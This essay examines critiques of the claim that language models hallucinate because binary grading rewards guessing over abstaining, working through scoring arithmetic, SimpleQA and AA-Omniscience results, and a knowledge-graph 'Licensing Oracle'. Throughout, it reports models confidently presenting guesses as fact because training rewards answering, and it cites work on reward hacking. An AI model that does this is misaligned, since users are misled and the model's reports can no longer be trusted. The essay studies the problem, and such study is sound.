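# Objections to the incentive explanation of language-model hallucination

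## The incentive explanation and three objections to it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Sometimes it presents a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. In May 2025, four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

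Developers have reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, released *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a preprint in September 2025, and an article in *Nature* followed in 2026. Their central claim, called the incentive explanation here, is that hallucination persists because the tests and rewards developers use favour a guess over an abstention, meaning a response such as "I don't know".

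The incentive explanation has two parts, each with a different kind of support. A theorem about pretraining explains where false statements come from, and an argument about scoring explains why later training fails to remove them.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

In pretraining, a developer fits a model to a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues any text the way the training text would probably have continued. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

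Their proof goes through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible errors, and sort the true from the false. Any base model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as true if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors), and as false otherwise. The theorem ties the two tasks together:

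error rate of the base model ≥ 2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and their probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimizes cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to real text, and a model with a large δ could lower that loss by scaling the probability of those statements up or down. So a base model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the rate.

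The sorting is harder for some kinds of fact than for others. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows rules, but birthdays follow no rule, so a model can't infer a birthday that it never saw in training. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

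The proof allows the model to memorise everything in its training text, including facts that appear only once. Those facts are used to estimate how many never appeared, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a naturalist who has seen many species only once can infer that many more remain unseen. The word "about" allows for some correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, these come to roughly one percentage point, plus δ, so the 20% in the example becomes about 19%.

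The theorem applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues say it is easy to build a system that doesn't hallucinate by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. They also list sources of error unrelated to unseen facts. Training text contains falsehoods that models repeat, some problems are too hard to compute, and sometimes the model is a poor fit for the task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer of 1.

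### Why binary grading favours a guess

Post-training follows pretraining and uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant. Developers could use this stage to teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise make something up, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the scoring rule discourages this.

Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is correct. Answering then earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining never gives a higher expected score, and answering does whenever p is above zero.

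An error penalty changes this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold, t. Read the other way, a tester who wants answers only above confidence t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. This is a slip, as its own formula yields 3.)

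Guessing a stranger's birthday, with p = 1/365, shows how much the expected score depends on L. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Birthday guess, p = 1/365 | Answer with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.99 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.99 | −0.60 |
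| 9 | 0.90 | −8.97 | −3.00 |

With no penalty, the birthday guess gains about 0.003 points on average. With a penalty of 3, it loses about 2.99. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving at a penalty of 1 but not at 3, so a model cannot respond well under every rubric without information about which one applies. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that testers state the threshold in each question's instructions in existing mainstream tests. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the others.

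By 2026 the remedy had changed more than the theory. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) records a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT in March of that year. The two-part argument is the same as in the preprint, but Kalai expands the printed threshold into an "open rubric", a scoring rule spelled out in the prompt. He also discusses two weaknesses of a flat penalty. The first is that a model can still gain by answering when it is unsure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a net score in 2026 that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model with better than even odds of being right still gains by answering. The second is that some errors are more harmful than others. A wrong birthday is harmless in idle conversation but dangerous in a hospital that uses it to match patients with treatments. The lecture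 also includes a test of the remedy, which the preprint lacked, in which four frontier models answered questions with the penalty stated in the prompt.

### How a scoring rule reaches the model

Publishing scores on a leaderboard does not itself change a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their influence must therefore be indirect, and it could occur in two ways.

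One way grading can encourage hallucination is through selection. Developers try many training methods and model versions and keep those that score well. Under binary grading, a version that always answers will beat an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure, so developers will tend to keep the version that always answers. OpenAI says accuracy scoreboards push developers towards models that guess.

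Selection works this way only if the tests that matter use binary grading. Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests. These were the tests behind two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, along with SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give an abstention no credit. The exception is WildBench, where another language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6. The sample is small, dates from mid-2025, and leaves out other kinds of tests, such as a bias test in the wider HELM collection where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Still, it is hard to dispute as a description of the headline numbers that developers were competing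 on at the time.

The more direct route is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which proposes a different reward, describes the standard one for short factual questions as one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly, about ten in a hundred guesses earn a point, and the algorithm reinforces them, while abstentions earn nothing. Over many such questions, the model learns to answer more often and abstain less. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to reward models, which are programs that score answers in place of human raters. If a reward model gives higher scores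 to long, confident replies than to accurate ones, training will move the language model towards detailed fabrication.

Both routes depend on the size of the gain as well as its sign. A model that guesses a thousand birthdays can expect fewer than three extra points, a difference that a developer comparing two versions could easily miss, and a training run would seldom produce a correct date to reinforce. The incentive to guess is much stronger on questions where a model has a one-in-three chance of being right. The birthday example therefore makes the logic clear, but the incentive in it is about as weak as it can be. A model might still guess birthdays because it has learned a general habit of answering from questions with better odds, but that is a further claim about how training generalises, which the arithmetic alone does not establish.

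### What "guess" means

In the incentive explanation, a guess is an answer that a model gives even though it is unlikely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams, which suggests a deliberate choice, but their derivation doesn't depend on one. Training can make guesses more common even if nothing inside the model ever compares the chance of being correct (p) with the threshold for answering (t), just as natural selection can make an insect look like a twig without the insect planning it. Richard Ackermann and Simeon Emanuilov, who reject the explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), object that the model "is not choosing to guess", but this definition doesn't require the model to choose.

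The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that hallucinations are guesses made without embarrassment. As a schoolboy he filled in "C" on multiple-choice questions when he did not know the answer, but he never wrote "John Smith" under a history question, even though doing so throughout school might have earned him a point. Embarrassment stops people from making that kind of guess, and a model has none. Alexander first meant to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. Lying involves holding back a truer answer, and a model that produces "John Smith" has no better answer to give.

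Alexander also goes beyond the definition by saying that the model knows its chance of being right is very small. He cites research in which internal features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. His claim about what happens inside models is empirical, and one can use the word "guess" without accepting it.

His account of training also needs correcting. He says that pretraining rewards a correct guess and does not punish a wrong one, but cross-entropy loss does punish wrong guesses, because any probability a model puts on wrong continuations is taken from the right one, which raises the loss. A base model that knows nothing about a person's birthday, but can tell that a date comes next, does best by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 days. It still names a specific day, because every sample from that distribution is a specific day. Wrong answers go unpunished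 under binary grading in post-training, which is where Kalai and colleagues place the reward for guessing.

### Three objections

A proof that guessing is rewarded does not show how many of a model's false answers are guesses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which otherwise takes an approach favorable to the incentive explanation, notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. The three objections each challenge the explanation on this point in a different way.

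Better rewards cannot help a model that has no reliable signal of whether its answers are correct. The rule "answer when p exceeds t" requires something in the model that tracks p, and *Incentives or Ontology?* denies that any such signal exists. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has only patterns of text and no access to the world, so it cannot detect when an answer lacks grounding, and a new reward will change its behaviour only superficially. Suppose a model is right on 40 questions out of 100 but cannot tell which. It does best to answer all of them if there is no penalty for errors, and none of them if the penalty is 1. No penalty will make it answer only the 40 it would get right. Such a model could still have perfect calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, by assigning 40% to every answer.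 It would lack discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). OpenAI disagrees, saying that knowing one's limits can be easier than being accurate, since a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori. The objection gains support if nothing in a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or output probabilities predicts correctness better than chance, or if retrained models abstain as readily on questions they would have got right as on the rest. It loses support if researchers find an internal signal that also works on unfamiliar kinds of question, and if retrained models abstain mostly on questions they cannot answer correctly.

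A different critic would say that many false answers are failures of recall or reasoning rather than guesses. A model may make a retrieval error, such as bringing up the wrong town when a singer's birthplace is stored in its weights, or taking a figure from the wrong paragraph of the right document. Or it may slip at the fourth step of a calculation and carry the mistake through to a confident conclusion. If the model is 95% confident in the result, it should answer under the threshold rule at a penalty of 3 or 9, and abstaining becomes the better choice only above 19, so no plausible rubric would catch the mistake. The preprint concedes part of this objection. It attributes the miscounted letters to a poor model and warns that a search tool may not help with such errors, though it adds that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search doesn't produce a confident answer. *Hallucination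 Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), which grades the evidence on models that reason at length, treats the build-up of unchecked claims and rewards that favour answering as separate hypotheses, and observes that a longer chain of reasoning brings more chances to correct an error as well as to make one. It calls for an experiment that assigns rewards at random and counts hallucinations, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions. Confident errors that survive a heavy penalty, but disappear once someone supplies the right passage or checks the steps, would support the objection. The objection would be weaker if the same errors turned out to carry low confidence or to vary between attempts, and if changing only the reward removed them.

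The remaining objection accepts the arithmetic but uses it against the incentive explanation. Under binary grading, the best response is the answer most likely to be correct. If a developer has successfully trained a model for accuracy, users already get that answer. A new reward then can't improve the answers and can only make the model withhold some, including correct ones. Suppose the model's best answer to each of 100 questions has a 30% chance of being correct. Answering them all yields 30 correct replies and 70 wrong ones, while a confidence threshold of 0.5 removes all 100. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking, which is a fact about the use and not a defect in the model. On this view, the incentive explanation has given a new name to the ordinary errors of a best estimate. The objection would be stronger if models that abstain more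 lost correct answers in about the same proportion as wrong ones, and if the answer a model gives in practice were also the one it gives most often when asked the same question many times. It would be weaker if models often failed to give their own most probable answer, or if a cautious model avoided many errors while losing only a few correct answers. OpenAI reports this last pattern for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

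## Is the most probable answer already the best one? Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Some critics argue that there is no bad incentive to correct, because a model trained for accuracy already gives its most probable answer. The objection's central mathematical point is correct, and it limits what proponents of the incentive explanation can claim.

### What an error penalty changes

The expected score for answering, p − (1 − p)L, rearranges to

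(1 + L)p − L

The penalty L is never negative, so the multiplier 1 + L is always positive and the score rises with p. The more probable of two candidate answers therefore scores higher at every penalty, and a heavier penalty widens the gap between their scores.

Suppose a model has three candidate answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Response | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
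|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate with p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Candidate with p = 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Candidate with p = 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate scores higher than the other two in every column, so the penalty doesn't affect which answer is best. It does affect whether the model should answer at all. With no penalty, giving the first candidate is better than abstaining. At a penalty of 1 the two options tie, and at a penalty of 3 the first candidate loses a point on average, so the model should abstain.

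A new penalty therefore can't turn a false best answer into a true one or make models more knowledgeable. But the critics' conclusion follows only if models can't abstain or errors do no harm. A critic might reply that errors do no harm to someone who is brainstorming or who will check every answer anyway. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about the value of L, and a test that sets L to zero for every question already favours answering over abstaining.

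The ranking result also depends on every wrong answer carrying the same penalty. Suppose a nurse asks about a dose, and a right answer earns 1 point. One candidate answer has a 0.5 chance of being right but loses 3 points if wrong, because the error is dangerous. Another has a 0.4 chance of being right and loses only half a point if wrong. The expected scores are −1.0 and +0.1, so the less probable answer is better.

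The critics' result holds for a flat penalty and all-or-nothing marking. If vaguer answers earned partial credit, the scoring rule would affect what a model answers as well as whether it answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The vague reply is more likely to be true, but a grader who wants an exact date gives it no credit.

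### The likeliest string and the likeliest truth

The objection also assumes that a model's output is the answer most likely to be true. But a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model, asked where a singer was born, gives 18% to "Leeds", 16% to "Leeds, England", 14% to "She was born in Leeds" and 30% to "Bradford", with the rest spread across other towns. The most probable string is "Bradford", even though the three Leeds strings add up to 48%.

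Choosing the most probable word at each step doesn't guarantee even the most probable string. If a model gives March a 60% chance, split evenly over three days, and gives October 12 the other 40%, it chooses March first. It then names a day with a 20% chance instead of October 12, which has a 40% chance.

The most probable answer to a question can also be a popular misconception that the model learned from its training text. Training for accuracy works against this, but it does so directly only on questions for which the grader has the right answer.

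Researchers seldom check whether a model could have given a better answer than the false one it gave. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audits 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five major venues between 2021 and 2025. About 14 of them conclude that a model needs external knowledge, and about ten of those never tested whether the error goes away with a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting. If rewording a question produces the right answer, the model had that answer available and failed to give it. An error penalty is an imprecise remedy in such a case, because it might teach the model to abstain from questions it could answer correctly with a better prompt.

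The same audit makes it harder to say how many reported hallucinations are ordinary best estimates. Only 35% of the papers define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as different from estimating uncertainty. Counts from this literature may therefore mix answers in which a model had high confidence with answers it rated only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

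### Sampling and the top answer

Many deployed models do not always give their top answer, because the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Take the three candidates again and assume that the probabilities are calibrated. The model gives the first answer half the time and is right on half of those occasions, and so on down the list:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

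A model that samples its answer is right 38% of the time, while one that always gives the most probable candidate is right 50% of the time. Sampling is never more accurate than giving the most probable candidate, because its accuracy is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

Developers can narrow this gap with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values make the top candidate more likely, and at 0 the model always picks it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that independently tests AI models, sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. At 0.6, the three candidates would come up about 61%, 26% and 13% of the time, and the model would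 be right about 41% of the time. This figure is only illustrative for a reasoning model, because such a model also samples the steps that lead to its answer.

For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The real date is in autumn. A model that always gave its most probable date would have given the same one each time, so at least two of the three answers did not maximize expected accuracy.

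But choosing the most probable date would hardly have helped. If the model's probability was spread almost evenly over the year, its most probable date was barely more likely than any other, and the user would have received the same wrong date three times. The larger mistake was answering at all. The variation is also some evidence that the model had little confidence in any of the dates. If it had put 90% probability on one date, three independent samples would all have differed from one another less than 3% of the time.

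Sampling therefore undermines the premise that users already get a model's best answer, but it does not support the incentive explanation either. Binary grading itself rewards giving one answer consistently. In the example, a model that puts all its probability on the first candidate earns 0.50 points per question rather than 0.38. That answer would still be wrong half the time, and a user who asked twice would no longer see the disagreement that might have warned them.

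### Whether a perfect estimator would still hallucinate

A stronger version of the objection is that hallucination would survive even perfect training. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, argue that it comes from estimation itself and not just from limited data or small models. They treat a question as having several hidden states, such as the different things the person asking might mean. An output is a "δ-hallucination" if its probability is no higher than a chosen cut-off, δ, under every one of those states, which means it fits none of the plausible readings of the question.

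Liu and colleagues' main argument uses squared error, the square of the distance between an estimate and the true value. The estimate that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which may not itself be a possible outcome. Suppose someone asks when a firm was founded, and the name could equally likely refer to a firm founded in 1900 or one founded in 1950. Answering 1925 gives a squared error of 25² = 625 in either case. Answering 1900 gives zero half the time and 50² = 2,500 the other half, or 1,250 on average. The answer that minimises expected squared error is therefore 1925, when neither firm was founded. They prove that infinitely many distributions cause this problem and that it also affects estimators close to the optimum. Hints about the intended meaning may not remove the problem if the estimator's output can change only gradually with its input.

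Language models, however, train on cross-entropy. For the question about the firms, cross-entropy is lowest when a model puts half its probability on 1900, half on 1950 and none on 1925. Any sample from that distribution is a year in which one of the firms was founded. Liu and colleagues say their results also hold for cross-entropy, because its optimal solution is the true conditional distribution. But a model that learns the true distribution won't average the two years, because that distribution keeps them separate. The averaging argument fits systems with continuous outputs better. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aithal and others that traces errors in diffusion models, which are common image generators, to blending between separate groups of training examples.

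Their definition also departs from the ordinary meaning of hallucination. If a question has a thousand equally good answers, each has a probability of 0.001, so with a cut-off of 0.01 every one is a δ-hallucination, while a falsehood repeated in half of the training text is not. The theorem about infinitely many distributions does not show that such distributions are common. Liu and colleagues do derive a minimum rate, but they assume that the average answers under the different hidden states vary independently around a common value, an assumption that is hard to interpret for facts such as birthdays. Their estimator also has no separate option to abstain, so the proof does not show whether an error penalty would help.

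*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives critics a stronger argument because it starts from log loss, which is what cross-entropy measures. It considers a system with limited memory that must report how confident it is that any given statement belongs to a set of facts. The theorem shows that the only optimal strategy gives every fact the same high confidence, and gives that same confidence to some non-facts. This holds even though log loss heavily punishes high confidence in a non-fact, which would seem to favor middling confidence for doubtful statements.

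Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 facts and 25 non-facts. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the system accepts all 125 and scores 100 − 75 = 25 points. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so it accepts none. Because all 125 have the same confidence, no penalty makes the system accept the facts and reject the non-facts.

This result limits what a threshold can do, but it concerns an idealised system that makes the best possible use of its memory, and it covers only methods that use only the final confidence value. A language model's hidden states might contain other information that separates the two groups, but experiments would have to establish this.

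### What changed between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

If the critics are right, a more cautious model should lose correct answers in about the same proportion as wrong ones. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on SimpleQA: o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini in its reasoning mode (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

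| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions at L = 1 | −51 | −4 |

An accuracy leaderboard would put o4-mini ahead by two points. But for every 100 questions, o4-mini, the older model, gives two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones, so any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

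From o4-mini to GPT-5-mini, errors fell by a much larger proportion than correct answers did. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it answered only 48 questions in 100, as GPT-5-mini did, it would have had about 12 right and 36 wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini had 22 right and 26 wrong. If both models were able to answer the same questions correctly, the newer model avoided nearly two-thirds of the errors by abstaining and lost only a twelfth of the correct answers.

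The published totals do not show whether GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered the same questions correctly, and GPT-5-mini might have been able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini but abstained on some of them. If GPT-5-mini abstained at random, it would get about 46% right when forced to answer everything, nearly double o4-mini's accuracy. The totals can't exclude this, but it would be a remarkable jump in factual knowledge between two small models.

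The comparison also can't show what caused the pattern. Kalai and colleagues say that strategic guessing raises accuracy and errors together, which fits the figures. But two separately developed models can differ in their training data, their size and many parts of their post-training, any of which could affect how often they abstain. OpenAI also chose this example to illustrate its own argument. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train the same model twice, changing only the reward.

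GPT-5-mini still guesses often. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 at a penalty of 1 and beat both models. More than half of GPT-5-mini's answers are wrong, so at that penalty it would have scored higher by answering fewer questions, provided it could identify which ones to skip.

### AA-Omniscience and models of similar accuracy

A larger set of models allows comparisons that do not depend on OpenAI's choice of example. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis that deducts points for wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only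 if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Another language model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the required precision, and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 0.5.

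Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out correct answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of its answers were false. The share of all questions that it got wrong is the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy). The SimpleQA figures give hallucination rates of about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-mini.

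A low rate is not enough to make a model useful. A model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was far from the top three in both accuracy and net score. Comparing rates is informative when the models get about the same number of questions right.

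Jackson and colleagues found that, in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Those rates imply wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions. A test that counted only accuracy would have scored the two models equally, although GPT-5 made about ten more errors per 100 questions. Repeating the test ten times on a sample of models barely changed their scores, so a gap of this size is unlikely to be noise.

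In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for a later pair of OpenAI models, both from 2026. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum effort, and accuracy rose by four points. If Sol had answered 56% of the questions correctly and Astra 60%, to take round figures, these rates would mean about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions for Sol and 20 for Astra. Artificial Analysis notes that some other models have reduced their hallucination rate only by losing accuracy, which is what the critics would expect. Astra did not lose accuracy, but it is also a new and generally more capable model, so we cannot attribute the improvement to a change in reward.

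Artificial Analysis measured Sol's 92% in the year after OpenAI researchers published their account of why models guess, and it was higher than GPT-5's 81%. Explaining the incentive evidently did not stop a leading model from answering almost every question, even when the prompt told it to abstain if unsure.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, removing questions that had become too easy. The table below shows the leaders listed on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November, along with the 2025 models for reference. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The sign ≈ marks figures calculated from the published ones.

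| Model and setting | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Fable scores higher when there is no penalty for wrong answers, and Carbon scores higher when the penalty for each is above about 0.54. This is the choice between more answers and fewer errors that the critics describe. Someone who can easily check each reply might reasonably prefer Fable. Carbon's results also show how much a model can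 reduce its errors while still answering most questions. About 93% of its answers were right, excluding partly correct ones, compared with about 76% of Fable's.

Leaked questions are unlikely to explain these results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between net scores on the public and the private questions.

A model can also be too cautious. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in the new version, at 4%, but did not reach the top three for net score. With so few errors, a net score of 46 or less means that it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. Carbon answered about 59% correctly and was wrong on only 5%. If Argon could have answered as many questions correctly as Carbon, its caution lost it about ten correct answers per 100 questions and prevented only two or three wrong ones.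 That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does several times as much harm as a correct answer does good. But Argon may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly than Carbon, and we can't rule that out from the scores alone.

Artificial Analysis has also made abstention count towards its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index, and a further 5% depends on a low hallucination rate. A model with 60 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 36 abstentions gets 6 points for accuracy and 4.5 for its hallucination rate of 10%, or 10.5 in total. If it answers ten more questions and gets five right, its accuracy rises to 65%, but its hallucination rate rises to about 26% and its total falls to 10.2. If it gets seven of the ten right, the total rises to 10.6. For this model, guessing raises the total only when the chance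 of being right is above roughly 0.6. The incentive is small, since it affects 5% of the index. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where an abstention still scores no more than a wrong answer.

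## The Licensing Oracle and the claim that a transformer cannot register ignorance

An error penalty can remove false answers without removing many correct ones only if a model can identify which questions to skip. Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Incentives or Ontology?* (December 2025) makes the fullest case that current language models cannot do this. It combines a philosophical argument from their first paper on hallucination with experiments from their second.

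### The argument from architecture

A transformer assigns probabilities to possible next words, and this procedure always produces an output. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that when a question goes beyond what the training text supports, the model "cannot suspend or abstain; it must continue".

Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a high probability means a continuation has many precedents, not that it is true, because a model learns its probabilities from how words occur together in text. On well-covered subjects, the continuation with the most precedents may well be accurate. When asked about an obscure scholar, however, the model fills the gap with something of the right form, such as an invented degree or a book that nobody wrote. They call such thinly covered areas "ontological boundary conditions".

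The Licensing Oracle concludes that nothing inside a transformer corresponds to ignorance. A person can notice that a memory is missing, but a transformer only has weaker support for every continuation and can't tell a rare fact from an absent one. On this view, the model learns "I don't know" from text like any other phrase, and produces it in contexts similar to those where it appeared in training. Rewarding abstention could therefore teach the model the wording, but not when to use it.

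Much of this argument agrees with the OpenAI preprint it attacks. *Incentives or Ontology?* describes OpenAI as attributing hallucination to badly designed rewards rather than to anything inherent in the model. The preprint's abstract invites that reading by saying that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing. But the preprint's theorem about pretraining also predicts errors on subjects that the training data barely covers, before any test or reward is applied, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't rely on transformers or next-word prediction. The remaining dispute is over whether post-training can teach a model to stop hallucinating.

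### How the Licensing Oracle works

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes a program that checks a model's factual claims before the user sees them. The program uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as three-part statements such as "Colorado River, length, 2,334 km". The paper's main graph holds 118,047 statements about US rivers, drawn largely from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

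The system retrieves the part of the graph relevant to a question and gives it to a language model, which writes an answer. Another model converts the answer into three-part statements. The system looks up each statement in the graph and checks it against a set of rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a statement is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the user gets "I don't know" instead of the answer.

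Ackermann and Emanuilov generated 17,726 five-option questions about rivers and used them to compare the Licensing Oracle with unaided models, fine-tuned models and ordinary retrieval, in which a search tool adds relevant passages to the prompt. They also tested the Oracle on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which. In the table, abstention precision is the share of abstentions that they count as appropriate.

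| Condition | Questions | Correct | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unaided | 4,208 | 42.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unaided | 12,174 | 50.1% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, unaided | 7,839 | 16.7% | – |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on facts | 17,725 | 8.5% | – |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini with ordinary retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% | – |
| Graph retrieval with the Oracle, rivers | 16,626 | 89.1% | 100% |
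| Graph retrieval with the Oracle, philosophers | 595 | 89.0% | 100% |

The Oracle let through no false answers in either domain, but it was no more accurate than ordinary retrieval, which had already raised Gemini's accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%. Ordinary retrieval had no way to abstain, so it got about 10 or 11 questions in 100 wrong. With the Oracle, about 11 in 100 ended in "I don't know" instead. At an error penalty of 1, the Oracle scores about 89 points per 100 questions and ordinary retrieval about 79, which is a real gain for anyone who has a good database of the relevant facts.

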